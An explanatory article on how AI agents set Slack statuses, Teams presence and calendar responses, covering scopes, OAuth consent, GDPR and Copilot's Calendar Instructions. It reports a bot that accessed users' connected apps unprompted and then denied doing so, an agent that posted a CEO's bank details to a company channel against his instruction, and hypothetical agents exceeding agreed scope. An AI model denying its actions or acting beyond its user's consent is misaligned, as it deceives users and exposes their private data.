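# AI agents that change a user's Slack status and calendar availability without asking

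## How software changes a status or a calendar

Workplace chat services and shared calendars show colleagues what a person is doing and when that person is free. People used to update this information by hand or let a simple rule copy it from the calendar to the chat service. AI agents now update it too. An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions in other services for a user. It can put a message beside the user's name, mark an afternoon as busy or turn down a meeting. Sometimes it follows an instruction the user approved weeks earlier, and sometimes it acts on what it infers the user would want.

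Suppose a product manager has a calendar block from 13:00 to 15:00 titled "Contract review". While she is away from her desk, she receives an invitation to a budget meeting at 14:00. Her agent reads the block, sets her Slack status to "Reviewing contracts until 3" and declines the meeting with an apology. By the time she returns, her colleagues have read the status the agent wrote, and the meeting's organiser has already made plans based on a refusal she has not seen.

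### Status, presence and availability

The agent changed two different kinds of data in that example, and a third changed without it.

A status is the short text and emoji that a user shows to colleagues in a chat service, such as "In a meeting". Slack puts the emoji next to the user's name wherever the name appears, and Slack tells users that colleagues can read the full text in the profile or by hovering over the emoji. Presence is the active or away signal beside the name. It mostly runs by itself: according to Slack's *User presence and status*, a guide for developers, the service marks a user as away after ten minutes without activity. The product manager's dot would therefore have changed at about 12:50, whatever her agent did. Availability is what a calendar tells others about when a person is free, busy or out of office, and it includes replies to invitations. (Slack's help pages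 use "availability" for the presence dot, which is an easy way to confuse the chat signal with the calendar.)

A Slack status only informs people. A colleague who reads "Reviewing contracts until 3" can still send a message, and the user's phone will still buzz. To stop that, the user needs Do Not Disturb, a separate setting that Slack says can pause notifications once or on a regular schedule. A person who sets a status by hand on a desktop can tick a "Pause notifications" box in the same window to do both. Software that writes a status has no such box among the status fields, so an agent that posts "Deep focus, please don't ping me" has to turn on Do Not Disturb separately to silence notifications.

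Presence is harder for software to fake. An application can make a Slack user who is working look absent by marking them as away, and it can restore the automatic rule, but Slack gives developers no way to force a user to appear active. The away setting overrides the automatic signal and persists between connections, so if an agent doesn't clear it, the user will keep appearing away until someone notices and changes it.

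Calendar entries have the strongest effects. An out-of-office entry can make the calendar service decline meetings without a further decision by the user or the agent.

### One Slack status change, step by step

To set the product manager's status, the agent needs a user token, a credential that lets software act in a service as a particular user. Slack's user tokens begin with "xoxp-". The token must also carry the users.profile:write scope. A scope is a named permission attached to an integration when the user authorises it, and an integration is the connection that lets one service or agent read or change data in another. Slack's *users.profile:write scope* describes this scope as permission to edit a user's profile information and status. The same scope also lets software replace or delete the profile photo. Slack has no narrower permission in that listing for an agent that only needs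 to set a status.

With the token in hand, the agent sends a request to a method named users.profile.set. The part that matters looks like this:

```
{
  "profile": {
    "status_text": "Reviewing contracts until 3",
    "status_emoji": ":memo:",
    "status_expiration": 1796742000
  }
}
```

The text can be up to 100 characters long and cannot contain formatting or mention another user. The emoji must exist in the workspace. The expiry is a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The value above represents 15:00 in London on 8 December 2026. When the request succeeds, Slack returns the complete profile. It also generates an event for the change, and any other software that subscribes to such events can react to it.

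If the agent sets the expiry field to 0 or leaves it out, the status never expires, according to Slack's *users.profile.set method*. The product manager's status would then still show her reviewing contracts on Wednesday morning and the following week, until she or some software cleared it. Reporting on a new link between Google Calendar and Slack, 9to5Google (2019) noted that users often set a status themselves and forgot it, so that a vacation message stayed up after the vacation ended. Those users at least knew about the status when they set it, but a user whose agent set it may not know there is anything to clear.

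To clear a Slack status, the software must send empty strings for both the text and the emoji. Slack returns an error if the software empties only one of them.

Slack asks developers to update profiles sparingly and limits each token to ten changes a minute to any one user's profile. The limit protects Slack's servers and would not restrain an agent that changes a status a few times a day. A status consists only of the three fields above, none of which records who wrote it. Unless the software adds a label to the text, colleagues see the same kind of line beside the product manager's name whether she typed it, a rule produced it or a model wrote it.

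### The equivalents in Google Calendar and Microsoft Teams

In Google Calendar, the software creates a special type of event. Google's *Manage focus time, out of office, and working location events* describes one type for focus time and another for being out of office, both available only on a user's primary calendar. Outside software has been able to create these events since November 2023; Google's *Read and write out of office and focus time events* (2023) suggested, for example, that a company could use people's holiday requests to block out their calendars automatically.

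Both types of event carry a setting for declining invitations, and for out-of-office events Google defines its three values:

- declineNone leaves every invitation alone.
- declineOnlyNewConflictingInvitations refuses those that arrive while the event is on the calendar and that overlap with it.
- declineAllConflictingInvitations refuses every overlapping invitation, including meetings that were on the calendar already.

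The software can set the message sent with declined invitations. Google's sample code for a two-hour focus block declines only new conflicting invitations, with the message "Declined because I am in focus time", and sets the user's Google Chat status to Do Not Disturb. One request therefore blocks the time, declines invitations and changes the chat status, which would take several separate changes in Slack.

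The product manager's agent can decline the budget meeting in two ways. It can read the invitation and decline it, or it can turn her "Contract review" block into a focus-time event and let Google Calendar decline the meeting automatically. With the second method, Google Calendar will also decline later invitations that overlap the block, even one from her largest client, without she or the agent having to look at them. If the agent picks the broadest setting, Google Calendar will also decline overlapping meetings she had already agreed to attend.

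Unlike statuses, focus-time and out-of-office calendar events must have a start and an end, so they expire even if everyone forgets about them. Expiry does not undo any refusals already sent.

Microsoft Teams works more like Slack. Software sets a status message by calling setStatusMessage, and it needs the Presence.ReadWrite permission to do this for a signed-in user. An expiry time is optional here too, and a message without one does not expire, according to Microsoft's *presenceStatusMessage resource type*. Other users cannot look up the expiry time through the programming interface, so a colleague's software cannot tell whether a message will expire. Teams keeps presence separate from the status message. Software uses a different call to set a preferred presence, which Teams shows instead of the automatic one as long as the user has a presence session, for example because they are signed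 in. Without a session, the user appears offline.

### Fixed rules, standing instructions and an agent's own initiative

Requests to change a status or a calendar look the same whatever software sends them, but how well a user can predict the result depends on what led the software to send them.

Fixed synchronisation copies information from one service to another by a rule written in advance. The Google Calendar app for Slack, for example, follows a rule that Slack publishes. The app sets "Out of Office" when an event's title contains OOO or PTO (paid time off), and "In a meeting" when the event has other invitees. It acts only on events that the user has accepted or that mark the user as busy. It never shows the name of the meeting, never replaces a status the user has set, and does nothing when two events overlap. Since 2022, Google Chat has also been able to show "In a meeting" or "In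 focus time" from the user's Google calendar (Google, 2022). This feature is on by default, but an administrator can disable it.

These rules are crude, so an event titled "PTO policy review" meets the test for "Out of Office" even when its owner is in the building. But a user who knows the rule can predict the result. The product manager's "Contract review" has no other invitees and neither abbreviation in its title, so Slack's calendar app would have left her status unchanged. Connectors such as Zapier let users build their own rules, but the defaults can be broad. Zapier notes that its ready-made link from Google Calendar to Slack status runs for every calendar event until the user limits it to out-of-office events.

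A standing instruction is a rule that the user approves once and an agent then applies repeatedly without asking. Unlike with synchronisation, the user writes the rule in ordinary language and a model has to interpret it. For example, if the rule is "When I'm in client meetings, show me as busy and turn down internal invitations", the model has to decide whether a call or lunch with a former client counts as a client meeting.

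Slackbot, Slack's own agent, can do most of what is needed to change a status or calendar without asking. Users can give it recurring tasks, which Slack says can each run up to three times a day. In October 2026 Slack added tasks that start when something happens, without a prompt from the user, and let users choose how much to delegate, from "ask me first" to "always for this task". Slack also says that, with the user's approval, Slackbot can set a status and create events in a connected Google or Outlook calendar. It is less clear whether a user can give that approval once for all future status changes. The examples in Slack's October announcement are a sales deal that moves to a new stage and good news posted in a channel, and statuses do not come up.

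The remaining possibility is that nobody mentioned a status. Suppose the product manager had only asked her agent to help her finish the contract review that day. The agent might reason that interruptions would slow her down, that a status would discourage them, and that the budget meeting could go ahead without her. Each step is plausible, but she said none of this. With a calendar rule, she could check the result against the rule, and with a standing instruction, she could at least argue about what her words meant. Here she has only the agent's guess about what would help her. Slack (2026) promoted Slackbot in similar terms in May, as an assistant that knows "what to do, when to do it", but the status changes Slack documents still wait for the user's approval, so they do not belong in this category yet.

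Products increasingly mix these approaches. Reclaim, a scheduling service, has a fixed status sync and an automatic Do Not Disturb. According to *Reclaim.ai*, its entry in Slack's app directory, the same integration now includes an assistant that creates or updates events in response to requests such as "Block two hours for deep work tomorrow morning." A model may therefore change the calendar, and a fixed rule may then update what colleagues see. A user who finds an odd status would have to work out which of the two produced it.

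### Slack's MCP server reads statuses but does not set them

Many agents made by other companies reach Slack through an MCP server, which offers agents a fixed list of tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Slack runs one, and people can use it from Claude, Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor without writing code. Through the server, an agent can do only what the listed tools allow, however it interprets the user's wishes.

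In October 2026, the tools on that list let an agent search messages and files, send and schedule messages, create channels, add emoji reactions, edit shared documents and look up a user's profile, including the status. None of them could set a status. For profiles, Slack requested only scopes that read user details and email addresses. The scopes for the server's tools did not include users.profile:write, which allows changes to a profile.

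Slack keeps adding tools to its server and could add one for statuses at any time, but it has not done so in 2026 so far. In May, Slack (2026) introduced tools for reactions, new conversations, channel members, custom emoji and reading files. In September it added structured lists, file uploads and a way to look up a user's channels, and its October release notes list nothing for statuses on the server. The method agents.sessions.setStatus, which Slack introduced in August, sets the status of a conversation with an agent, not the status beside a person's name.

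An outside agent therefore needs another way to change a Slack status. Its developer can register a Slack app with the users.profile:write scope and call users.profile.set directly, as in the request above. Or the user can connect a third party's tools, which may do much more than Slack's own. RNWY, a directory of agents and tools, lists one outside MCP server with 142 Slack tools, including one that turns on Do Not Disturb for the user. The Official MCP Registry, a central list of such servers, had not yet verified that server's publisher. Slackbot needs neither method because it is part of Slack.

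An agent can also change the product manager's Slack status even if she has refused it any permission in Slack. If she has switched on the Google Calendar sync, an agent that can only edit her calendar can add a busy event with "OOO" in the title. The calendar app will then show her as out of office in Slack, provided that no other event overlaps and she has not set a status herself. Accepting a meeting for her has a similar effect when the meeting begins.

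## What a user agrees to when connecting an agent

Before an agent can change the product manager's status or answer her invitations, someone has to give it access to her accounts. Usually she does this herself, by clicking "Allow" on a screen that lists the permissions the agent's developer has requested. That click can let the agent act in her name for years, but the screen rarely settles whether she wants any particular change.

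### The authorisation screen

The screen is part of OAuth, an open standard that lets a person give software access to an account without handing over the password. Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* describes the process for Slack:

1. The app sends the user to a page on slack.com. The link contains the app's identifier and the scopes its developer wants.
2. The user approves or refuses the request.
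3. If she approves, Slack sends her browser back to the app with a temporary code, which expires after ten minutes.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token. To do so it must also present a secret that Slack issued to the developer, so a stolen code is useless by itself.

The user takes part only in step 2, when the developer can request access for the app to act under its own name and, at the same time, access for it to act as the user. In Slack's sample response, a single approval produces both a bot token and a user token.

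What colleagues see depends on which token the app uses. Ussery (2026), an engineer at Slack, writes in *Bot and user tokens explained* that messages sent with a bot token appear under the app's name, while Slack treats anything done with a user token as if the user had done it. That includes changing a status. Ussery also writes that a user token indicates that a user's actions triggered the event, which is only loosely true of agents. An agent can use a token that a product manager granted in September to set her status in December while she is asleep. The token identifies her as the person whose authority the agent used, though she may not have decided to change her status.

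A user can also connect the wrong workspace. A developer can suggest the intended workspace in the link, but if the user is signed in to a different one, Slack drops the suggestion without notifying the app. A user who notices the mistake can switch workspaces before approving.

By default, the agent's access lasts until someone ends it. Slack's *Using token rotation* describes a safer arrangement in which each access token expires after 12 hours and the app renews it with a second credential, a refresh token, without the user seeing anything. Rotation limits how long a stolen token works, but it does not shorten the user's grant.

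An agent's permissions can also accumulate. If the product manager first lets an app read channels and months later approves a request to edit her profile, her token will carry both scopes. Slack offers no way to remove one scope from a token, so she would have to revoke the whole token and authorize the app again. The agent may therefore have permissions she approved on several occasions, and she may remember only the most recent approval.

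A user can refuse any scopes the developer has marked as optional and still install the app, but she has to accept the required ones.

Some agents never show a consent screen. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, lists three other routes into work accounts: the user's saved passwords, a long-lived access key the user creates, and software that runs on the user's laptop and sees whatever the user can see. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises agents that can sign in to websites that have no programming interface. An agent that signs in with the user's password is not limited by a list of scopes and can do almost anything the user can do on the site.

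Product makers compete to make connecting easy. In *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, McAteer (2026) explains that a Grok Bot user finds the plugin, clicks it and signs in through the browser. He connected a customer-support service this way through his work account, and a bot then checked it for new tickets every fifteen minutes. McAteer considers this ease the product's real novelty. It benefits busy people, but it also leaves users very little time to think about what the agent will be able to do.

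### When an administrator has to approve

By default, members of a Slack workspace can install apps without approval. Workspace owners can change this so that members may install only pre-approved apps and must request any others (Slack, *Manage app approval for your workspace*). The same approval process covers agents that use Slack's MCP server, which Slack opens only to Marketplace apps and apps that a company has built for itself.

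When an owner approves an app, they approve its scopes, and the app's behaviour can later change within those scopes. For apps built in-house, Slack notes that developers can add new steps and workflows under the same scopes after approval. Owners can choose which optional scopes to approve, according to Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace*. If a developer changes an app's scopes, members may need to request it again, although Slack lets them keep using the existing version if the company refuses the new scopes. Restricting an app doesn't remove it from people who already have it, so the owner has to uninstall it to do that.

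Microsoft has moved towards requiring an administrator to approve apps' access to email and calendars. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* reports that Microsoft put organisations with the default configuration on a stricter policy in August 2025, and that by late November the policy also covered Outlook calendar permissions. Under it, an administrator has to approve new third-party apps that want such access. Microsoft (2026) added further email and calendar-server permissions from June. These changes make an earlier warning by Heaton look too broad. Quoting Microsoft's documentation, Heaton says that if a company has never changed its settings, any employee can give any app access to their own email and calendar.

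The change has two large gaps. Companies that wrote their own consent policies keep them. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* also makes clear that apps people had already approved keep their access, so an agent that an employee connected in early 2025 may still be able to edit her calendar. Heaton's advice to look first at what is already connected is therefore more reliable than his account of the default. Topedia's list of the 2025 additions covers mail, calendars, chats and meetings, but not presence. If Microsoft has left presence out, an employee could still let an agent change her Teams status without an administrator's approval, though not her calendar.

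An administrator's approval means that the company allows the agent. It does not tell anyone what the employee has agreed to.

### Authorisation, consent and instruction

A click on "Allow" can blur three different things:

- Authorisation means that the software can act. The agent holds a credential that the service will accept for this request.
- Consent means that the user has agreed to this kind of act.
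- Instruction means that the user wants this act now.

The product manager can give any of these without the others. If she tells an agent to set her status to "At lunch" but the agent reaches Slack only through Slack's own MCP server, the agent has her instruction but no tool to carry it out. If she has agreed that an agent may decline meetings when she is ill, the agent has her consent to do so but no reason to act on it while she is well.

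Slack and Google can check only authorisation by themselves. When a request to change a status arrives, Slack can tell whether the token is valid and has the right scope. The request has no field for what the user agreed to, and even if it did, a developer could fill it in falsely. Disputes arise over consent and instruction, which depend on what the user and the agent told each other.

Suppose a user connects an agent to keep her Slack status up to date. The scope that allows this also lets the agent edit her name. The agent infers that colleagues overlook statuses and adds "(busy until 3)" to her display name. Slack accepts the change because she authorised the scope, even though she agreed only to have her status updated.

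The user's click is most sensibly read as agreement to what she connected the agent to do, and the agent should ask before doing anything else the scope allows. The developer might point out that the screen mentioned profile information, but she didn't choose a broad permission over a narrow one, because Slack didn't offer her that choice. Even if the developer had marked the scope as optional, she could have refused it only as a whole.

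Calendars are different because narrower permissions exist. Google lets developers ask for read-only access, which is all an agent needs to send a summary of the day each morning. Suppose the developer also asks for permission to edit events, for a future feature, and the product manager clicks "Allow". The developer later adds automatic replies to invitations, and the product manager finds that the agent has declined three meetings.

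If a user has already given an agent permission to change her Slack status and calendar, the developer can add a feature that does so without showing her a new permission screen. Had the developer first asked for read-only access, the feature would require a second request, which she could refuse. Announcing the feature by email is better than nothing, but a user who doesn't reply hasn't agreed to it.

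A pop-up can be clearer than a list of scopes. A user who reads "Let your assistant update your status during meetings" and clicks "Turn on" has consented to those updates, but not to the assistant declining invitations, even if the same feature can do that. If the feature is already running and the only button is "Got it", clicking it only acknowledges the message.

Grok Bot's background activity resembles the "Got it" version. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports the findings of Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at the security company NewCore. The bot periodically runs without a prompt and uses the user's credentials to access connected apps. During set-up, a brief message tells new users that the bot keeps working while they are away and interacts with their apps. The message soon scrolls off the screen, and users don't have to agree to it. The documentation mentions automatic check-ins,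 but not that they access connected apps.

The bot asks before it changes anything in an app, so a check-in should not set a status by itself. Hoorvitch objects to access that users did not know they had allowed. The check-ins left no trace in the chat, and when users asked, the bot denied doing anything. NewCore reported this on 4 November. Eight days later, a setting for "proactive messages" appeared. It is on by default, and a team's administrator can turn it off.

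### What European law counts as consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, sets a stricter test for consent than a click. Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The United Kingdom kept the same definition when it left the EU. Under Article 7, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. The organisation must keep the request separate from other matters and write it in plain language. It must also let the person withdraw at any time, as easily as they consented.

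An authorisation screen can meet the GDPR's conditions for consent, but many may not be "specific" enough. Scopes describe abilities, such as editing events, whereas the GDPR requires consent to cover particular purposes, such as declining invitations that clash with focus time. A user who knows only that an agent can edit events doesn't know what she is agreeing to. For her consent to be informed, she also needs to know at least which organisation is responsible for the data and what it will do with them.

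Under the GDPR, consent must be unambiguous. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, exclude silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. Showing a message that scrolls past during set-up would not be enough to obtain consent. Nor would turning a feature on by default, if the company's only argument were that the user had not objected.

A Slack user who wants to withdraw consent for only one thing has to revoke the agent's whole token. A developer can avoid this by adding a switch to the app that stops status changes. But if only an administrator can use the switch, as may be true of Grok Bot's new setting, an employee who supposedly consented by seeing a message has to ask someone else to withdraw her consent.

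The condition that consent be freely given is the hardest to meet at work. If the product manager's employer introduces an agent that reads everyone's calendar and asks staff to click "Accept", she may wonder what her manager will think if she refuses. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fear or real risk of harm. It concludes in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* (2020) that consent should not be the legal basis for most processing of data at work.

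The Board does allow exceptions. In its example, a film crew will be working in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere and face no penalty. Under German law, consent at work is also more likely to count as freely given when the employee benefits from it or shares the employer's interest. An optional status helper might qualify if employees who declined it could still set their own statuses and nobody kept a list of them. A helper that also told managers how much focus time people took would be much harder to defend.

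Most workplaces process employees' data on a legal basis other than consent. Article 6 of the GDPR provides five, including the performance of a contract, a legal obligation and the organisation's legitimate interests. An employer that runs a shared calendar will usually rely on its legitimate interest in coordinating work. It must weigh that interest against those of its employees and tell them what it does with their data, and they have a right to object. If the product manager signs up for an assistant privately, the provider may rely on its contract with her for the processing it needs to deliver the service.

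The "Allow" screen can be confusing because it looks the same whether or not the company is relying on the employee's consent under the GDPR, and Microsoft calls the click "user consent" in its settings. A company can have a sound legal basis for processing her calendar without having her consent in the GDPR's sense. A legal basis is also different from an instruction, so even if her employer may lawfully run an agent on her calendar, that doesn't mean she wanted to miss the budget meeting.

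### How Shane Mac's bank balance reached his colleagues

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent to send him a monthly report on his own finances, according to Heaton's summary of an October 2026 Business Insider report. The agent had read-only access to Mac's bank accounts. He wanted nobody else to see the report, so he instructed the agent to post it in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat he had set up for his agents.

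On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel of Mac's company's Slack. The post appeared under Mac's name and listed his personal bank balance, his savings and his largest expenses of the month. According to *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026), it also itemised the costs of a home gym he was building in a barn, down to the septic drains. His head of product messaged him, thinking he had meant to share the company's balance. When Mac confronted the agent, it apologised and offered to delete the post.

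Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent. All his agents shared the same connections, so the finance agent could post there too. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. The published accounts rest largely on what Mac wrote and the screenshots he posted, but they are consistent with SpaceXAI's statement in its product announcement that a user's bots share a computer.

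The finance agent was therefore authorised to post in the company's Slack. Mac had consented to one agent using Slack. Nothing in the accounts suggests that he meant to include the others, and his instruction was to post somewhere else.

The read-only permission worked in that the agent moved no money. But a read-only scope limits only what an agent can do inside the bank account, not where else the agent uses what it has read. Each of Mac's permissions would probably have seemed reasonable on its own, but the combination caused the harm.

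Connecting Slack for one agent connects it for all of them. SpaceXAI presents the shared computer as an advantage, because work can continue while the user is away, and a customer could read that sentence carefully without realising that the agents also share the Slack connection. Ancell's article remarks that Mac should have read the fine print, but doing so probably would not have helped.

A status could leak private information in the same way. Suppose the product manager lets one agent read her personal calendar and another update her Slack status. If the two share their connections, her colleagues could read "At the fertility clinic until 3" beside her name. She would have authorised both connections, each for a good reason.

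Mac responded by disconnecting everything: Google, his calendars, his bank and his payments. That was safe, but he lost the help he had set the agents up to provide.

### The case for narrower access

A user can avoid Mac's all-or-nothing choice by giving an agent less access from the start. A user with several agents should give each its own connections, so that no single agent accidentally gets permission both to read a bank account and to post at work.

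In *My AI agent gets his own calendar*, the developer heyjonny explains that he wanted his agent, Eddie, to manage his appointments but would not give it the private calendar he shares with his girlfriend. He did not want to risk the agent making a mess of it, and he saw no need for the agent to know everything about him.

At first the agent suggested sending the developer calendar files to import, but this was tedious on his phone. So he and the agent built a small server where the agent maintains its own calendar. The developer subscribes to it, and its events appear on his phone alongside his other events. A password and a hard-to-guess address keep strangers out. He says it works well so far.

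If the agent fills its own calendar with wrong entries, his private calendar is unaffected, and he can get rid of all the agent's entries at once by unsubscribing. He has authorised the agent to do about as much as he consented to, so he doesn't have to rely on it to stay within what he agreed to.

An agent confined to a separate calendar can do much less. It can't see when he is busy, so it may suggest a dentist's appointment during his girlfriend's birthday dinner. It also can't answer invitations sent to his main calendar. The product manager would lose more, because her colleagues check her main calendar to see when she is free, and Google allows focus-time and out-of-office events only there. Such an agent could not have declined the budget meeting or protected her afternoon.

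Companies face a similar trade-off. Heaton argues against banning personal agents outright, because people respond by forwarding work email to private accounts, where the company has no control. He recommends Microsoft's middle setting for most small firms, which lets employees connect apps from verified publishers if the apps ask only for low-risk permissions. A named person decides on all other requests.

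Google also offers a middle option for calendars, a permission that lets software see when a person is busy but not the titles of the events. With that permission and a calendar of its own, the product manager's agent could propose times that suit her but could not decline anything. If she also let it set her Slack status, it could write "Busy until 3" but not "Reviewing contracts until 3", because it could not see what the event was.

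## Standing instructions that act without asking each time

The product manager can tell Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to decline Thursday's budget meeting. In January 2026, Microsoft began letting users answer invitations by typing requests into Copilot's chat. She can also tell Copilot to decline every meeting that clashes with another one. She has seen the Thursday meeting, but this second request is a standing instruction that also covers meetings nobody has proposed yet. By giving it, she consents in advance to a whole class of acts without approving any of them individually.

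How much a user's approval of a standing instruction covers depends on how well she could foresee what the agent would do. A bank customer who sets up a standing order fixes the payee, amount and date, so she knows about every payment in advance. "Always remove cancelled meetings" is almost as predictable. "Decline low-priority meetings" is much less predictable, because the model has to rate each meeting's priority, and the user can't know those ratings when she approves the rule.

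### Calendar Instructions in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft calls its version of these rules Calendar Instructions. A user types a rule into Copilot in ordinary language, such as "Always accept meetings from my manager if my calendar is free", then approves a confirmation to save it. According to Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot*, the rules run in the cloud, so they apply even when the user's desktop app is closed. Microsoft says setting one up takes less than two minutes.

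A rule can do four things with a meeting:

- Accept it, for example when a particular person sends the invitation.
- Decline it because of its subject, a keyword, its time or a clash with another event.
- Follow it, which tells the organiser that the user wants to stay informed but leaves her time free. She can ask Copilot for a recap afterwards.
- Remove it from the calendar if the organiser has cancelled it.

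Microsoft introduced the feature in stages. In a notice to administrators, it scheduled a worldwide, English-only release from late January to early March 2026 for people with a Copilot licence who used the new Outlook or Outlook on the web. On 27 April, *Copilot in Outlook* (Sareen, 2026) announced a wider set of features for email and calendars. Microsoft planned to release the calendar features by early May to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme. Its notice listed classic Outlook, Teams and mobile phones among the affected platforms, but *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the calendar tools initially worked only in Outlook for Windows and on the web.

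Microsoft (2026) enabled the spring features by default for everyone with Copilot whose organisation let them use agents. But Copilot cannot act on a calendar by itself until the user selects "Allow Actions" in its chat and saves at least one instruction.

Microsoft gave administrators no new controls. Its existing policies for Copilot agents apply, so a company may not be able to let its staff use agents while preventing those agents from declining meetings automatically. Microsoft told companies that already allowed agents that they didn't need to do anything, though they might want to warn their helpdesk.

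Copilot acts only on the signed-in user's calendar. It keeps a history of what it has accepted, followed, declined and deleted, with an explanation for each action.

### Four invitations from a manager

Microsoft's example about accepting a manager's meetings looks simple. Suppose the product manager saves it. She works from 9:00 to 17:30, Monday to Friday, and has entered those hours in Outlook. Her manager is David, and his assistant is Ruth. Four invitations arrive for the following week, and her calendar is empty at all four times:

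- Tuesday at 10:00: David proposes a half-hour catch-up.
- Wednesday at 15:00: David proposes a review of the product roadmap. The product manager has promised to be at her son's school play, which she never put on her work calendar.
- Thursday at 19:00: David proposes a call with a customer in California.
- Friday at 11:00: Ruth sends an invitation to a planning meeting on David's behalf.

Copilot accepts the Tuesday catch-up, as the product manager would have. She had this kind of meeting in mind when she approved the rule.

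Even an ordinary invitation can cause trouble, though. In *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?*, Koskela (2026) describes a manager who kept finding openings in Koskela's calendar for more important calls. Copilot accepted them before Koskela could intervene, which by his account was what he had set it up to do. But people aren't always free when their calendars are empty, and when he answered invitations himself, he could look at each one and suggest another time. One half-joking blog post can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a user can dislike the results of a rule that works as intended.

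The school play is a harder case, even though the rule is unambiguous here. The product manager's calendar is free on Wednesday at 15:00, so Copilot accepts, as would a more capable model with the same information. She meant "if I am free", but Copilot can only check whether her calendar is free. Leaving the play off her work calendar did no harm before she had the rule, but now it has led Copilot to tell her manager that she will attend.

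She could prevent this by blocking the time as busy, without a title, but she would have to remember to do it for every private commitment. The developer who kept his shared family calendar away from his agent had good reasons, but he would face this problem more often than someone who let an agent see everything. An agent that could read her email might find the school's message and leave the invitation alone, breaking her rule to do what she wanted. She would probably be grateful this time, but less so if the agent ignored her rule because of a play that her husband was attending instead.

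Copilot probably won't accept the customer call on Thursday evening, even though the user's instruction includes "always" and her calendar is empty, because Microsoft says the feature respects the working hours set in Outlook. Microsoft doesn't explain in the notice whether Copilot would decline the invitation or leave it unanswered. Copilot should leave it unanswered, because she never asked it to decline anything.

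Working hours can't be an absolute limit either. One of Microsoft's sample instructions tells Copilot to follow all meetings after 5pm. Another, in Topedia's *Agentic Outlook Calendar capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, covers large meetings outside working hours. The model may therefore have to decide whether the product manager meant "always" to override the hours in her settings. Her rule doesn't distinguish between a 19:00 call with a customer in California, which she might welcome, and a routine catch-up at the same hour, which might annoy her.

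Whether Copilot accepts Friday's invitation depends on how it interprets the word "from". If Ruth creates the meeting in David's calendar, Outlook normally names David as the organiser and shows that Ruth sent it for him. If she creates it in her own calendar, she is the organiser, and David's name may appear only in the message. The product manager would want to attend in both cases. If Copilot checks only the organiser, it will miss some of David's meetings. If it treats everything Ruth sends as coming from David, it will also accept her invitation to a fire-safety briefing. Microsoft doesn't explain in its guide which interpretation Copilot uses.

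The product manager can close this gap by adding "including meetings Ruth sends for him", if she thinks of it. Copilot may also handle such invitations twice. Microsoft (2026) planned to make Copilot available from April in mailboxes that assistants manage for other people. Copilot could then help Ruth with an invitation in David's mailbox and accept it in the product manager's calendar before David or the product manager has read it.

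### Automatic rescheduling

Copilot can also move meetings. The user turns on this option for one event or series at a time and can choose acceptable days and times. It works only for personal appointments and one-on-one meetings.

Suppose the product manager meets a designer every Monday at 14:00 and has allowed Copilot to move the meeting to any time from Monday to Wednesday afternoon. If she accepts or schedules another meeting at 14:00, Copilot moves the designer meeting to the nearest free time within those limits. It does this only if the new event shows her as busy or out of office. Microsoft says the designer meeting stays where it is if she is only tentatively attending the new event.

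These limits make automatic rescheduling more predictable than most Calendar Instructions. She has chosen the meeting and the acceptable times, and "nearest" leaves little to interpret. Copilot also stops managing the meeting if anyone adds a third person or if the designer declines, because declining could mean he wants another time or no meeting at all.

She may not foresee how the change looks to the designer. He receives an ordinary update, as if she had moved the meeting herself. Microsoft acknowledges this and says it is considering how to improve it.

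A user can also ask for such a meeting in a sentence. One of Microsoft's sample instructions is to schedule a weekly meeting with the user's manager on Monday afternoons and reschedule it when conflicts arise. This is convenient, but "when conflicts arise" leaves out the details a user needs to predict what the feature will do.

### When several rules apply

Outlook has a separate setting that automatically declines invitations that conflict with existing events. Microsoft warns that if a user has both this setting and a Copilot instruction, the setting might act before Copilot evaluates her other instructions.

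The product manager's rule should avoid this conflict, because it applies only when her calendar is free and the built-in setting applies only when it isn't. That depends on both using the same definition of "free", so an event she has marked as tentative could still cause a problem. Microsoft says tentative events don't count as conflicts for automatic rescheduling, but its guide to Calendar Instructions doesn't define "free".

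Now suppose she removes the condition and writes "Always accept meetings from my manager", because she wants David to be able to interrupt anything. He invites her to an urgent call at 14:00, during her "Contract review" block. The built-in setting declines the call at once, so the rule she wrote for him has no effect. An instruction to follow the quarterly review could fail in the same way if the review clashed with another meeting.

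Microsoft says the built-in setting "might" act first, so she can't rely on either outcome. It recommends using either the setting or an instruction, and suggests replacing the setting with "Always decline meetings that conflict with existing meetings". Then only one system would respond to invitations, but she would have one instruction to accept David's urgent call and another to decline it. Microsoft's guide doesn't specify which takes priority. She would do better to write one instruction with an exception, such as "Decline meetings that conflict with existing ones, unless my manager sent them".

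One rule can also trigger another. If David's urgent call falls during her Monday meeting with the designer, Copilot may accept the call under her instruction and then move the designer's meeting to Tuesday under the rescheduling option. Microsoft's conditions for rescheduling refer to events that "you accept", and it isn't clear whether an acceptance by Copilot counts. If it does, one invitation from David changes three people's calendars. A chat service that takes her status from her calendar will also show her as in a meeting. She may have approved these settings months apart without considering how they would interact.

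### From rules to goals

With a standing instruction, the user decides when the agent should act and what it should do, instead of giving it a goal and letting it work out how to get there.

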